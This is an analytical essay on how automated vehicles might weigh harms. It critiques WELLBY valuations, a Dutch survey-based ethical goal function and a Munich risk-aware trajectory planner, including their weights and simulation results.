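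Disability probably falls between these cases, though this varies with the condition. Long-term illness and disability are consistently among the factors associated with the lowest wellbeing in Britain, so people do not adapt fully to every condition. Mental illness in particular seems to have a lasting effect.

The value of preventing an injury depends heavily on how far people adapt to it. If a spinal injury at age 30 lowers life satisfaction by three points for the remaining 50 years of life, the person loses 150 WELLBYs. If they adapt, so that the reduction shrinks to half a point after the first year, the total loss is 27.5 WELLBYs. A safety barrier that prevents such injuries would then be worth less than a fifth as much.

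Adaptation has the opposite effect on the value of saving a disabled person's life. If a wheelchair user's satisfaction returns almost to where it was, her death loses almost as many WELLBYs as anyone else's. QALYs led to the same conflict, and switching to WELLBYs only changes which survey the values come from.

The meaning of a recovered score is also uncertain. A man who answers 8 before an accident and again two years later may have found new sources of satisfaction, or may now be judging his life against a lower standard.

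### Where the neutral point lies

The evidence for setting the neutral point at 1 is weak, as HM Treasury more or less admits. In the small British study that asked people directly, their answers placed it at about 2. HM Treasury thought this might be too high, because more people give scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. But people in great distress may go on living out of hope, fear or duty to their children, so suicide rates are poor evidence of where life stops being good for someone.

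Raising the neutral point has consequences that many people would find unacceptable. People in very bad health report an average life satisfaction of about 5. With the neutral point at 5, another year of life at that score counts for nothing, so a planner that used individual scores would record no loss if someone with that score died. If a pedestrian with a score of 4 died 40 years early, it would record a gain of 40 WELLBYs. Even with the neutral point at 1, her death would count as a loss of 120 WELLBYs, less than half of the 260 for someone at 7.5 who lost the same number of years.

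A designer can avoid this by using the same average for everybody, much as the US transport department uses one VSL. That protects unhappy pedestrians, but treating everybody equally is the designer's choice and doesn't follow from the wellbeing scale. The designer still has to choose a neutral point to compare the average with, and that choice affects which road the car takes.

### Effects that surveys cannot detect

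A three-minute delay or a 1 in 10 million risk does not change anyone's answer about life "nowadays". The WELLBY score for the two roads is therefore a calculation from assumptions, and no survey could check it directly. HM Treasury advises against using the method for small, uncertain effects, and gives "marginal road safety improvements" as an example.

Researchers can measure brief experiences by asking people how they feel from moment to moment. Such a survey could show that being driven feels a point or two worse than being at home. But a point of momentary happiness need not equal a point of life satisfaction, and HM Treasury has no standard method for valuing momentary feelings in money.

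The effect of dirty air on life satisfaction is somewhat easier to detect. In London, an extra 10 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre goes with a fall of about 0.5 points, slightly more than the effect of unemployment. That seems too large to be the effect of the gas alone, since polluted streets also tend to be noisy and crowded. Studies abroad found falls of 0.08 points for the same increase in sulphur dioxide and about 0.05 for coarse particles. HM Treasury prefers to value air pollution through its known effects on health and ecosystems, because people may notice only the pollution they can see or smell.

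Surveys can't measure the harm from the 2 kg of CO2, because most of the people it will harm have yet to feel the effects and many have not been born. An analyst would have to predict the harm and then convert it to WELLBYs. Bressler's central estimate of deaths per tonne of CO2 implies an expected 0.45 millionths of a death from the 2 kg. If each death took ten years from someone with a life satisfaction of 6, and the neutral point were 1, the loss from the emissions would be about 23 millionths of a WELLBY, nearly as much as from the crash risk. With the neutral point at 5, it would be 4.5 millionths. The fast road would still come out ahead in the bottom row of the table, by 17.4 to 14.5.

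### Satisfaction or willingness to pay

The best reason to prefer WELLBYs to money is that they need no adjustment for income, since a point of life satisfaction counts the same for rich and poor. With the Treasury's coefficient of 1.96 on log income, another £1,000 a year adds 0.13 points for someone on £15,000 and 0.03 for someone on £60,000.

HM Treasury reports that what people expect to make them happy often doesn't, and that their choices of jobs and neighbourhoods don't always match what they later experience. An impatient passenger may tell the car to hurry and be no happier for arriving three minutes early, but a price based on her choices would still include her impatience. Her satisfaction also depends on what others have, so a colleague's pay rise can lower it, and ordinary money values don't include that loss.

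People often have good reasons for choices that lower their satisfaction. Someone who gives up a comfortable job to care for a sick parent may expect to be less satisfied and still think it right. The Office for National Statistics asks separately whether people find the things they do worthwhile, but the WELLBY leaves out those answers. It also misses most of the value people place on things they never use, such as a distant forest or a historic building. People sometimes prefer a worse outcome from a fair process to a better one from an unfair process, so a pedestrian might object to being put at risk without her consent even if her satisfaction never changed.

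A deeper objection, from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, is that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, and may then report being satisfied with very little. For example, families beside a dangerous road may have stopped letting their children play outside years ago. If they no longer expect anything else, their scores may not show the loss, and a planner relying on those scores would see little reason to slow the traffic.

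Unemployed people keep reporting low scores, which suggests that people don't resign themselves to everything. Sen's point still holds for the losses they do get used to, because someone who scores 7 could be either content or resigned. A planner could allow for this by also checking something concrete, such as whether a child can cross the road safely.

### Turning WELLBYs back into pounds

If every effect is already measured in WELLBYs, multiplying them all by £13,000 doesn't change which road is better. Problems start when analysts add the result to costs that people actually pay.

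Suppose a scheme charges £1,000 to a man on £15,000 a year and raises his life satisfaction by 0.1 points for a year. At the standard value his gain is worth £1,300, so the scheme passes. But on the Treasury's own estimate of the effect of income, losing £1,000 lowers his satisfaction by about 0.135 points, so he ends up worse off. Using a single price therefore removes the advantage that WELLBYs had over money.

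Income weights can restore it. The UK government allows analysts to apply them to a group's monetary gains and losses, with an exponent η of 1.3. If the man belongs to a group with half the median income, his £1,000 counts as about £2,460, and the scheme fails. The government also requires analysts to show the unweighted result, so officials may see the scheme pass on one figure and fail on the other.

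The conversion to pounds also relies on willingness to pay, which the WELLBY was supposed to replace. The low end of the Treasury's range depends on the price of a QALY, which researchers derived from what people said they would pay for safety. If the neutral point moves from 1 to 5, the same method raises the price of a WELLBY from £10,023 to £23,386, because a QALY then covers only three points of life satisfaction. The loss from the pedestrian's death falls from 260 WELLBYs to 100, but its value in pounds falls only from £2.6 million to £2.3 million. The value in pounds of avoiding a year of unemployment or aircraft noise more than doubles.

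Travel time has a very low value on this measure. At £13,000 per WELLBY, an hour of travel that feels one point worse costs £1.48, and one that feels ten points worse, the most the scale allows, costs £14.84. The US transport department's figure of $21.80 reflects what people would give up to have the hour for something else, which dividing a year's satisfaction by 8,760 hours measures poorly.

When all the benefits are measured in WELLBYs, officials can compare the cost per WELLBY without converting the benefits to pounds. In an HM Treasury example with invented figures, one support programme costs £2,000 per patient and produces 0.63 WELLBYs, and another costs £550 and produces 0.55. The first costs about £3,160 per WELLBY and the second £1,000. This comparison shows which programme is more efficient, but not whether either is worth its cost. Similarly, a car that scores roads in WELLBYs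 needs to convert between WELLBYs and pounds only if one of the roads has a toll.

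## Weights from people's choices: a Dutch goal function for automated vehicles

Designers can also take their weights directly from the choices people make between pairs of outcomes, without starting from dollars, QALYs or WELLBYs. In December 2025 a team in the Netherlands published such weights for automated vehicles. A car that followed the weights for life-and-death cases literally would kill a pedestrian rather than briefly enter a bus lane and injure her severely.

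### Telling a machine what to achieve

In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) proposed that people give an autonomous machine a goal function, which specifies the utility of every possible outcome of its actions. They argued that nobody can write a procedure for every situation the machine might meet, because there are far too many combinations of situations and actions. The goal function can include rules, norms, constraints and moral values.

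Assigning every outcome a utility puts travel time, injuries and emissions on one scale, with no need for an outside unit such as the dollar. But somebody still has to decide how many points to subtract for an injury compared with a delay.

### Augmented utilitarianism

An injury can seem worse if the car ran a red light than if the victim ran into the road. A utility function that scores only the resulting state, written U(s′), gives both cases the same number if the injuries are the same. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, proposed a different form:

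Uₓ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the action, a is the action, s′ is the situation after it, and x is the person judging. The score can therefore depend on who acted, what they did and who suffered, as well as on the result. Aliman and Kester call this approach augmented utilitarianism. They base it on psychological research suggesting that moral judgements depend on all these things and on the judge's feelings and experience.

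A traditional utilitarian could reply that U(s′) can represent the same information, because a full description of the result includes how it came about. That is mathematically correct, but the longer form is still useful because designers might otherwise record the injury and leave out the red light.

To get from one person's scores to a society's, Aliman and Kester suggest adding them up:

U = sum over all people n and all factors i of wᵢₙ × fᵢₙ(Cᵢ)

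Each Cᵢ is a measurable factor or a group of related ones, fᵢₙ is a curve that converts it into a value for person n, and wᵢₙ is the weight that person gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the procedure is like a vote in which everyone splits one ballot among the factors. People need to agree only on which factors may count, how to combine the answers, and how to check whether the result works.

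The formula compares people's gains by giving everyone the same total weight. This gives people equal influence only if their curves cover the same range. If one person's values run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the second person has far more influence on the total.

Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, stress that the framework is descriptive. It provides an empty structure for whatever values a user or a society chooses, so it cannot show whether a society's weights are good. They expect any set of values to need correction and want people to revise the function regularly. In an earlier paper, they compare this to holding elections.

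### The experiment

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, tried to fill in such a function with data. Kester and co-author Werkhoven had also written the 2018 proposal. The team recruited 89 people on a university campus and removed two after checks for inattentive answers. Of those recruited, 78 percent were students, 80 percent were aged 18 to 24, and only 8 percent travelled mainly by car.

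Each participant made 24 choices, drawn at random from a pool of 30 scenarios. A scenario offered two possible outcomes of the car's action, described in words, and participants could also choose neither. The outcomes differed on six attributes, each with four levels:

| Attribute | Mildest level | Most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | Death |
| Psychological harm | None | Severe trauma |
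| Victim's responsibility | Ran into the road without looking | Pushed into the road |
| Victim's age ("fair innings") | Over 80 | Child |
| Legality of the car's action | Fully legal | Severe violation, such as running a red light |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | Major pollution or destruction |

In one scenario, both options caused a minor injury and slight distress. In the first option, the car committed a minor infraction, did a lot of environmental damage and hit a person over 80 who was a victim of outside factors. In the second, it broke the law severely, did little environmental damage and hit a younger adult who was not to blame.

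The researchers used the five attributes that people had ranked as most relevant in earlier experiments (Gros, Werkhoven and Kester, 2025) and added environmental harm because participants had suggested it. They left out time delay, and no attribute covers the probability of harm or the number of people hurt. The resulting goal function cannot be used to choose between the fast road and the slow road, because it gives no weight to the three minutes saved and treats a 1 in 10 million risk of death the same as a certain death.

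### A rule first, then a sum

Gros and colleagues class outcomes with no injury or a minor one as "non-critical", and outcomes with a severe injury or a death as "critical". If one option is non-critical and the other is critical, the car takes the non-critical one, whatever their other attributes are. Avoiding serious physical harm therefore has lexical priority. If both options are in the same class, the car adds up the weights for that class for each option and takes the one with the higher total.

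The rule came from a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm dominated the other attributes. The main experiment never paired a critical option with a non-critical one, because the researchers expected participants to avoid the serious harm every time. That expectation is reasonable, but it means the 87 participants never faced the choices that the rule decides.

It is also unclear why the absolute line should fall between minor and severe injuries. No traffic violation can justify a severe injury when a minor one is possible, but a violation can outweigh the difference between a severe injury and a death. Some participants said they would rather let a person over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. If the child's other injuries were minor, the rule would save the older person instead.

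A real car would also need a threshold for how high a risk must be to make a case critical. If any chance of death were enough, every trip would be critical. If the threshold were 1 in 1,000, a risk just above it would override everything else, but one just below it would not.

### How choices become weights

Within each harm group, the researchers used a discrete choice model called the multinomial logit. It gives each option a utility, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and assumes that people choose options with higher utility more often but not always. The probability of choosing option A over option B or neither (N) is:

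P(A) = e^U(A) ÷ (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(N))

If almost everyone chooses A or B rather than neither, the chance of each being chosen depends only on the difference between their utilities. Equal utilities give each option a 50 percent chance. A 1-point difference gives the option with the higher utility a 73 percent chance, and a 2-point difference gives it 88 percent. Software then searches for the weights, called coefficients, that make the answers people gave most probable.

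The ratio of two coefficients is an exchange rate. Suppose a survey about roads produced coefficients of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per 1 in 10 million risk of death. People would treat that risk as equal to four minutes. This is the same rate as in the first two-road example, where the fast road scored −42 and the slow road −43. If the coefficient for CO2 were −0.2 per kilogram, the logit utilities would be −4.2 for the fast road and −4.3 for the slow road, and the model would predict that 52 percent of people would choose the fast road.

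If every coefficient were ten times as large, the exchange rates would be the same, but 73 percent of people would choose the fast road. The overall size of the coefficients therefore measures how consistently people choose, and only the ratios describe their trade-offs. The overall size has no effect on a planner that always picks the option with the higher utility, so it would send every car down the fast road even if 48 percent of people preferred the slow one.

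In the Dutch study, each level of an attribute has its own coefficient, so the exchange rates apply to steps between levels. The table gives the change in utility for the main steps, calculated from the coefficients that Gros and colleagues published.

| Step | Critical cases | Non-critical cases |
|---|---|---|
| No injury to minor injury | – | −1.12 |
| Severe injury to death | −1.15 | – |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
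| Victim fully to blame to not to blame | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Victim over 80 to aged 20–49 | −1.77 | −0.15 |
| Victim over 80 to a child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legal action to minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.60 |
| Legal action to severe violation | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Minimal to high environmental harm | −0.60 | −0.66 |

### How well the model predicts

To test the approach, the researchers divided the choices into five parts. They fitted the model to four parts, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. With "neither" answers left out, the model was right 63.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results for the five parts ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 percent.

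No model that makes one prediction per scenario could have come close to 100 percent, because the participants disagreed. Gros and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.29. If the answers were split about evenly between the first and second options overall, two people facing the same scenario disagreed roughly 36 percent of the time. Predicting the majority's choice in every scenario would then be right at most about 77 percent of the time. Compared with that limit, 63.8 percent is a respectable result.

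But the prediction test did not test the published coefficients, because the researchers had first removed or merged so many levels that only about 14 parameters remained, out of the original 23 for critical cases and 25 for non-critical cases. The parts also contained 417 or 418 choices each, neither of which is a multiple of 24, so the researchers must have divided up choices rather than people. Most of the people whose answers the model predicted were probably also in the data used to fit it, and most of the scenarios certainly were.

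The researchers also report a strong fit to the data, with scores of 0.43 and 0.46 on a measure where 0 means no better than a null model that gives all three answers an equal chance. But participants chose "neither" only 3.4 percent of the time. Against a null model that accounted for this, the scores would be roughly 0.23 and 0.28.

### Taking the life-and-death numbers literally

Suppose a car can either obey the law and kill a pedestrian, or run a red light and severely injure her, with everything else equal. In critical cases, severe injury has a coefficient of 0.455 and death has a coefficient of −0.697, so death scores 1.15 points lower than severe injury.

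- Killing her legally scores −0.70.
- Injuring her after running the red light scores 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.42.

The car would kill her, and the model predicts that 67 percent of participants would make the same choice. Even the mildest infraction, briefly entering a bus lane to avoid an obstacle, lowers the score by 1.71 points, so injuring her that way scores −1.26, which is still worse than killing her legally.

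The participants probably didn't want this. When the researchers asked which attributes a car should always consider, every participant chose physical harm and only 13 percent chose legality. 21 percent thought a car should never consider legality.

### Why the numbers come out this way

Every option in a critical scenario involved either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference between their coefficients, 1.15, affects the choice and needs explaining. The positive coefficient for severe injury therefore does not mean that people liked injuries. Adding 1 to the coefficients for severe injury and death and subtracting 1 from both coefficients for psychological harm would change none of the model's predictions.

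The weights for psychological harm may include part of the penalty for a death. Pilot participants found it unrealistic for someone to die or suffer a severe injury while anyone involved felt little distress, so the researchers allowed only moderate distress or severe trauma in critical scenarios. If deaths mostly came with severe trauma, the two effects would be hard to estimate separately. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the steps to death and to severe trauma together subtract 1.70 points, less than the 1.87 for a severe violation and slightly less than the 1.71 for the bus lane.

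A bigger problem is that the pool contained only 12 critical scenarios, which give only 12 comparisons between a first and a second option, however many people answer. The model has to estimate 14 steps, one each for physical and psychological harm and three for each of the other four attributes. The 12 comparisons alone cannot determine 14 numbers, so the rest of the information must come from the "neither" answers, and there were only 72 of those across all 30 scenarios.

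Many of the estimates are therefore strongly correlated. In the critical model, 13 pairs have a correlation stronger than 0.8, so if one estimate in a pair is wrong, the other probably is too. Gros and colleagues interpret some of these correlations as evidence of how participants connected moral ideas, such as severe trauma and responsibility. But the correlations more likely show which effects the scenarios failed to separate, a possibility the researchers themselves raise for one pair.

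Other results also suggest that the individual numbers are unreliable. A brief trip into a bus lane gets a larger weight than speeding through a residential area (1.71 against 1.24), and harm to an adult under 50 gets a larger weight than harm to a child. The standard errors for those two age groups are over 0.6, so the data can hardly distinguish them.

The problem may also lie in the weighted sum. People may strongly dislike a car that breaks the law and still leaves someone disabled, yet accept the same violation when it saves a life. A model with one fixed penalty for a violation cannot represent both views. The researchers did not test for such interactions. Asking participants a few direct questions, in which they choose between the car running a red light and someone dying, with everything else equal, would show whether the problem lies in their preferences or in the model.

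The two models' coefficients do not share a unit, so they cannot be compared directly. Gros and colleagues note that severe trauma has a coefficient of −1.99 in non-critical cases and −1.54 in critical ones, and suggest that people pay more attention to avoidable suffering when physical risks are low. But the difference could also arise because people answered the non-critical questions more consistently. Ratios within each model are safer to compare. The step from moderate distress to severe trauma weighs 0.29 times as much as a severe violation in critical cases and 1.45 times as much in non-critical ones, so their suggestion may well be right. However, no ratio connects a minor injury in one model with a death in the other, and the goal function can do without one only because the rule already determines the choice in every such case.

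### Whether an average preference can justify a weight

Even if a larger study fixed all these problems and measured public preferences accurately, designers would still need a reason to build those preferences into a car.

One reason to take the weights from people's choices is that the people at risk should have a say. Gros and colleagues compare disagreement about cars to disagreement in a democracy, which can govern people with different values. The comparison has some force, because otherwise a few engineers usually choose the weights. But a logit model lacks a democracy's limits on what a majority may do to a minority. The sample of 87 people from one campus also doesn't resemble an electorate, and the researchers accept that their function represents students rather than universal principles.

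Age is the hardest case in the study because participants often called it wrong to favour younger victims, yet age still affected their choices. The researchers note that favouring younger victims has been described as illegal in Germany. Age also mattered in the Moral Machine, a far larger online experiment that gathered 40 million decisions. According to *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, most of its participants preferred to protect the young, though critics deny that the experiment represents society's views.

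A bigger sample would not settle whether a car should act on that preference. If millions of people preferred to spare members of their own ethnic group, hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to program a car to do so. Someone who thinks age is different needs an argument, for example that an old person has already had the chance of a full life. That argument could be unsound even if the survey showed that people find it attractive.

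Researchers therefore make a moral decision when they choose the attributes. Gros and colleagues left out social status, a possible attribute in their framework, to keep the experiment simple, although some participants asked for it. If the researchers had included it, the logit model would have produced a coefficient for a victim's status as readily as for an injury.

The average also hides disagreement between individuals. If six people in ten gave a victim's age a weight of −2 and the other four gave it 0, the average of −1.2 would match nobody's view. Gros and colleagues suggest finding groups with similar values and building a goal function for each, but two cars with different functions would expose the same pedestrian to different risks. Letting owners choose the function raises another problem, since *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*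 warns that people's preferences for their own cars are likely to be more self-serving than those they recommend for cars in general.

*Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some scholars would combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. Experts could reject an attribute such as social status, or notice that the weights put a bus lane above a life. They would need to give reasons that other people could examine, because the opinion of a few experts justifies the weights no better than the average response of 87 students.

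### Revising the weights with the public

Gros and colleagues call their model a first step and do not claim that its weights are ready for use. They propose a repeating cycle in which regulators set limits, designers turn public preferences into rules, developers build and test the system, and all three groups use experience from the road to revise their work. Next, the researchers would show people the car's decisions in simulations, explain which attributes led to them, and ask whether those people agree. If people consistently objected, the researchers would change the weights or add interactions and new attributes. They would also repeat the experiment in other countries.

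This would probably catch the bus lane problem, because few people would approve after watching the car kill a pedestrian to avoid a minor infraction, especially if they had read the explanation.

The designers could not tell from that objection what to change, however, because two different changes would make the car enter the bus lane. They could double the step from injury to death to 2.3 points, or cut the penalties for violations to less than 1 point. But at present the car would also kill someone who caused the danger rather than severely injure someone who did not, because the difference in blame counts for 1.89 points. Doubling the step to death would reverse that decision, but cutting the penalties would not, so the designers would have to ask about that case too, and about many others.

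Revision helps less when the public approves of an unjust decision. If most people are content for a car to spare the young at the expense of the old, every round of feedback will confirm the weight on age. Regulators could still forbid that weight, but they would need a reason from outside the survey, perhaps a principle of equal treatment.

The choice of test matters for the same reason. Aliman and Kester suggest testing a goal function by its effect on wellbeing or on public satisfaction with the system. Average satisfaction could rise while a small group, such as the residents of one dangerous street, bore most of the risk. Those residents might also get used to the risk, as Sen warned, and stop complaining.

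The participants in each round also decide how much weight to give people who cannot take part. Children are among the possible victims but are unlikely to be asked. People not yet born cannot be asked, and in critical cases the Dutch students gave even major environmental destruction about a third of the weight of running a red light.

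## A trajectory planner that weighs risk against speed and comfort

The Dutch goal function has no attribute for the probability of harm, but almost all the choices a car makes in traffic involve small probabilities of harm. To pass a cyclist, it has to choose a speed and a distance at which a collision is possible but very unlikely. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that makes such choices by scoring risk, speed and comfort together. The preprint *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, and Nature Machine Intelligence published a later version of the paper in 2023. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), added weights from a survey and fuller tests.

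### One planning cycle

A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at each point along it. Ten times a second, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds, with different speeds and positions across the road.
2. A neural network predicts where each nearby road user will go, as a most likely path with a spread of probability around it.
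3. From these predictions and the sizes of the vehicles, the planner calculates the probability of a collision on each trajectory.
4. It estimates how badly each collision would hurt the people involved.
5. It multiplies probability by harm to get a risk for every road user on every trajectory.
6. It sets aside trajectories that are impossible to drive, that lead to a collision or that are too risky.
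7. It scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost until the next cycle.

The collision probability covers only uncertainty about where other people will go, so if the sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner assigns her zero risk.

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much a collision between A and B would change A's velocity:

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

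Here the m's are masses, the v's are speeds and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian crossing in front of it at 1 metre per second. Her velocity changes by about 9.6 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5, so she suffers nearly all the harm.

A second formula converts the change in velocity into harm between 0 and 1:

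H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. For vehicles, c_area depends on which side takes the impact. H is the probability that a collision causes an injury of class 3 (serious) or above on the US transport department's six-class scale.

The risk to each person is then:

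R = p × H

where p is the probability of the collision. If p is 1 in 100,000 and H is 0.6, the risk is 6 in a million. Because both factors are probabilities, R is the chance that the trajectory leaves that person with a serious injury or worse. The risk changes from moment to moment, and the planner uses the highest value in the two seconds, since adding the values up could count the same collision several times.

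### What goes into the cost

The total cost of a trajectory is a weighted sum, with lower values better:

J_total = w_risk J_risk + w_mobility J_mobility + w_comfort J_comfort

The mobility cost rises as the car's speed departs from its target speed. The comfort cost rises with acceleration and with jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. The risk cost is itself a sum of four terms:

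J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B ÷ n) J_R

Each term expresses a principle for distributing risk among the n road users.

| Principle | Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | J_B | Sum of everyone's risks, divided by n |
| Equal risk | J_E | Average difference between two people's risks |
| Protection of the worst-off | J_M | Greatest harm to anyone, raised to a power γ |
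| Responsibility | J_R | Sum of each person's risk times their share of responsibility, r |

These principles can conflict. Suppose two people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision whichever trajectory the car takes, but the harm would differ.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Risk to each person, per million | 1 and 9 | 6 and 6 |
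| Total risk, per million | 10 | 12 |
| Difference in risk, per million | 8 | 0 |
| Greatest harm | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Trajectory A has the lower total risk, while B is more equal and better for the worst-off person. With the thesis's weights of w_B = 0.53 and w_E = 0.12, the first two terms come to 0.53 × 5 + 0.12 × 8 = 3.61 for A and 0.53 × 6 = 3.18 for B. The planner would choose B, and the term for the worst-off person would widen the gap.

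The term for the worst-off depends on the size of the harm and ignores the probability of a collision. If the person facing a harm of 0.9 on trajectory A had only a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision, the total risk on A would fall to 1.09 per million, against 12 per million on B, but B would still score better on this term. The equality principle can also give very bad results when used alone. Geisslinger gives an example in which following it would mean choosing the certainty of the greatest possible harm to two people over a 10 percent chance of slight harm to one of them. He combines the principles because each one fails in some cases like these.

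### A limit on risk

Before scoring trajectories, the planner checks each one against a maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues sort trajectories into four levels: valid, over the risk limit, leading to a collision, and physically impossible. The planner chooses from the best level that contains any trajectories. If no trajectory is valid, it drops speed and comfort from the cost function and minimises J_risk alone until a valid one appears. Staying under the limit therefore has lexical priority over arriving on time, but below the limit the planner trades risk against speed.

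In one simulation, the car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a risk limit it overtakes, because the penalty for driving so far below its target speed outweighs the risk, but it stays behind when the limit is 1 in 10 million. The planner needs no rule about overtaking or safe distances, but it must look far enough ahead. If it looks one second ahead instead of two, it can begin to overtake before it has calculated how dangerous that is.

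The limit applies to a single trajectory, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a whole journey. If every two-second stretch of an hour's drive carried a risk of 1 in 10 million, the hour would carry a risk of about 1 in 5,600. That would make the car very dangerous, so a limit of this size makes sense only if the risk is far below it for most of the drive.

### Who was hurt in the simulations

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some come from recorded traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios are much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 CommonRoad competition, the winning planners solved 36 percent of the scenarios in the first phase and 50 percent in the second.

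He compared the "ethical" planner with a standard one that ignores risk and a selfish one that considers only the risk to its own car. He also ran planners that used one principle each. None of these runs included comfort or the limit on risk. He also left out responsibility, because the other road users in CommonRoad follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

| Planner | Harm in own car | Harm to others | Part of this to unprotected people | Total harm |
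|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Lowest total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal risk only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Each figure is the sum of the harm values of the simulated collisions. Harm in the car itself is high partly because the car can also hit walls and the edge of the road.

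Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut harm to unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists, by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm in its own car rose by 0.51, and the average risk to that car was about 50 percent higher. Geisslinger's figures also imply that most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, for whom harm rose from 3.16 to 4.23, although he describes the result as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the automated car.

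The fairness terms seem to have had little effect. A planner that only minimised total risk caused less harm overall than the ethical one (14.90 against 15.21) and almost as little to unprotected people (1.58 against 1.50). It still protected pedestrians because the harm formula gives high harm values for them. The planner that only protected the worst-off did almost as badly as the one that ignored risk, and it hurt unprotected people more than the selfish planner did. Because it ignored probability, it could accept a likely collision to avoid a slightly worse but very unlikely one.

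Small differences in the table may not mean much, because they come from few crashes. In the preprint, which gave all the principles equal weight, Geisslinger and colleagues found that harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The large gap between these two planners and the standard one is more convincing.

Adding the risk limit to the ethical planner reduced total harm further, to 12.00 with a limit of 1 in 100,000. A limit ten times stricter brought it back up to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to slowing down or stopping, which can cause crashes when the traffic behind never brakes. If so, the increase is due more to the simulator than to the stricter limit.

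The harm figures don't show how much progress the planner gave up. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, ran the Munich method on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios and found that it completed 70.7 percent of them. They then added a penalty for high total risk and improved the network that predicts other road users' movements. Completion rose to 78.0 percent and total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to unprotected people rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest that they may have put too much weight on total risk. The total harm they found for the original method is also well above the 15.21 in the thesis, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the test setup.

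The planner was still a prototype when Geisslinger finished his thesis. It needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on one processor core, or 270 milliseconds for 100 candidates, but the car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds. The ethical terms account for almost none of the extra time, since they are simple sums once the planner has calculated the risks. TUM (2023) said that road tests would follow in the university's research vehicle, EDGAR.

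### What the harm scale leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues use a scale that counts every injury from class 3 upwards, including death, the same. They say that they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but counting them the same is itself a judgement. Suppose one collision has a 50 percent chance of causing a class 3 injury and no chance of anything worse, while another has a 20 percent chance of a class 3 injury and a 20 percent chance of death. The planner scores them 0.5 and 0.4, so it ranks the second as better. With the US transport department's fractions, which count a class 3 injury as 0.105 of a death, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.22, and the first would be much better.

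A scale based on QALYs would also separate these outcomes, but the car would have to guess people's ages and disabilities. The Munich scale needs only what sensors can roughly estimate, and it treats injuries inside and outside the car the same way. Pickering and Burnham used a different measure for each and had to match the two by judgement. They treated a crash as low risk for the occupants unless the front of the car crumpled by more than 0.59 metres.

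The planner also has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, so it seems to count a full minibus as one road user, like a car with only a driver.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, raised two objections to minimising harm that apply to planners like this one. His first example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimises harm will always hit the one with the helmet, which punishes him for being careful. The Munich planner avoids this because its formula has no variable for helmets, which makes its decision fairer even though its estimate of harm is cruder.

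Goodall's other objection is that a car leaving more room around heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash, will end up closer to small, cheap ones, whose owners may be poorer. The Munich formula includes mass, so this objection does apply. The equality term could offset some of the effect, but its weight of 0.12 may be too small to make much difference.

### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights and the risk limit should come from a social consensus among all road users. They also say that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings, and leave open how far that is acceptable. Individual settings are hard to reconcile with a consensus, because a passenger who picks her own setting also picks the risk for pedestrians who never agreed to it.

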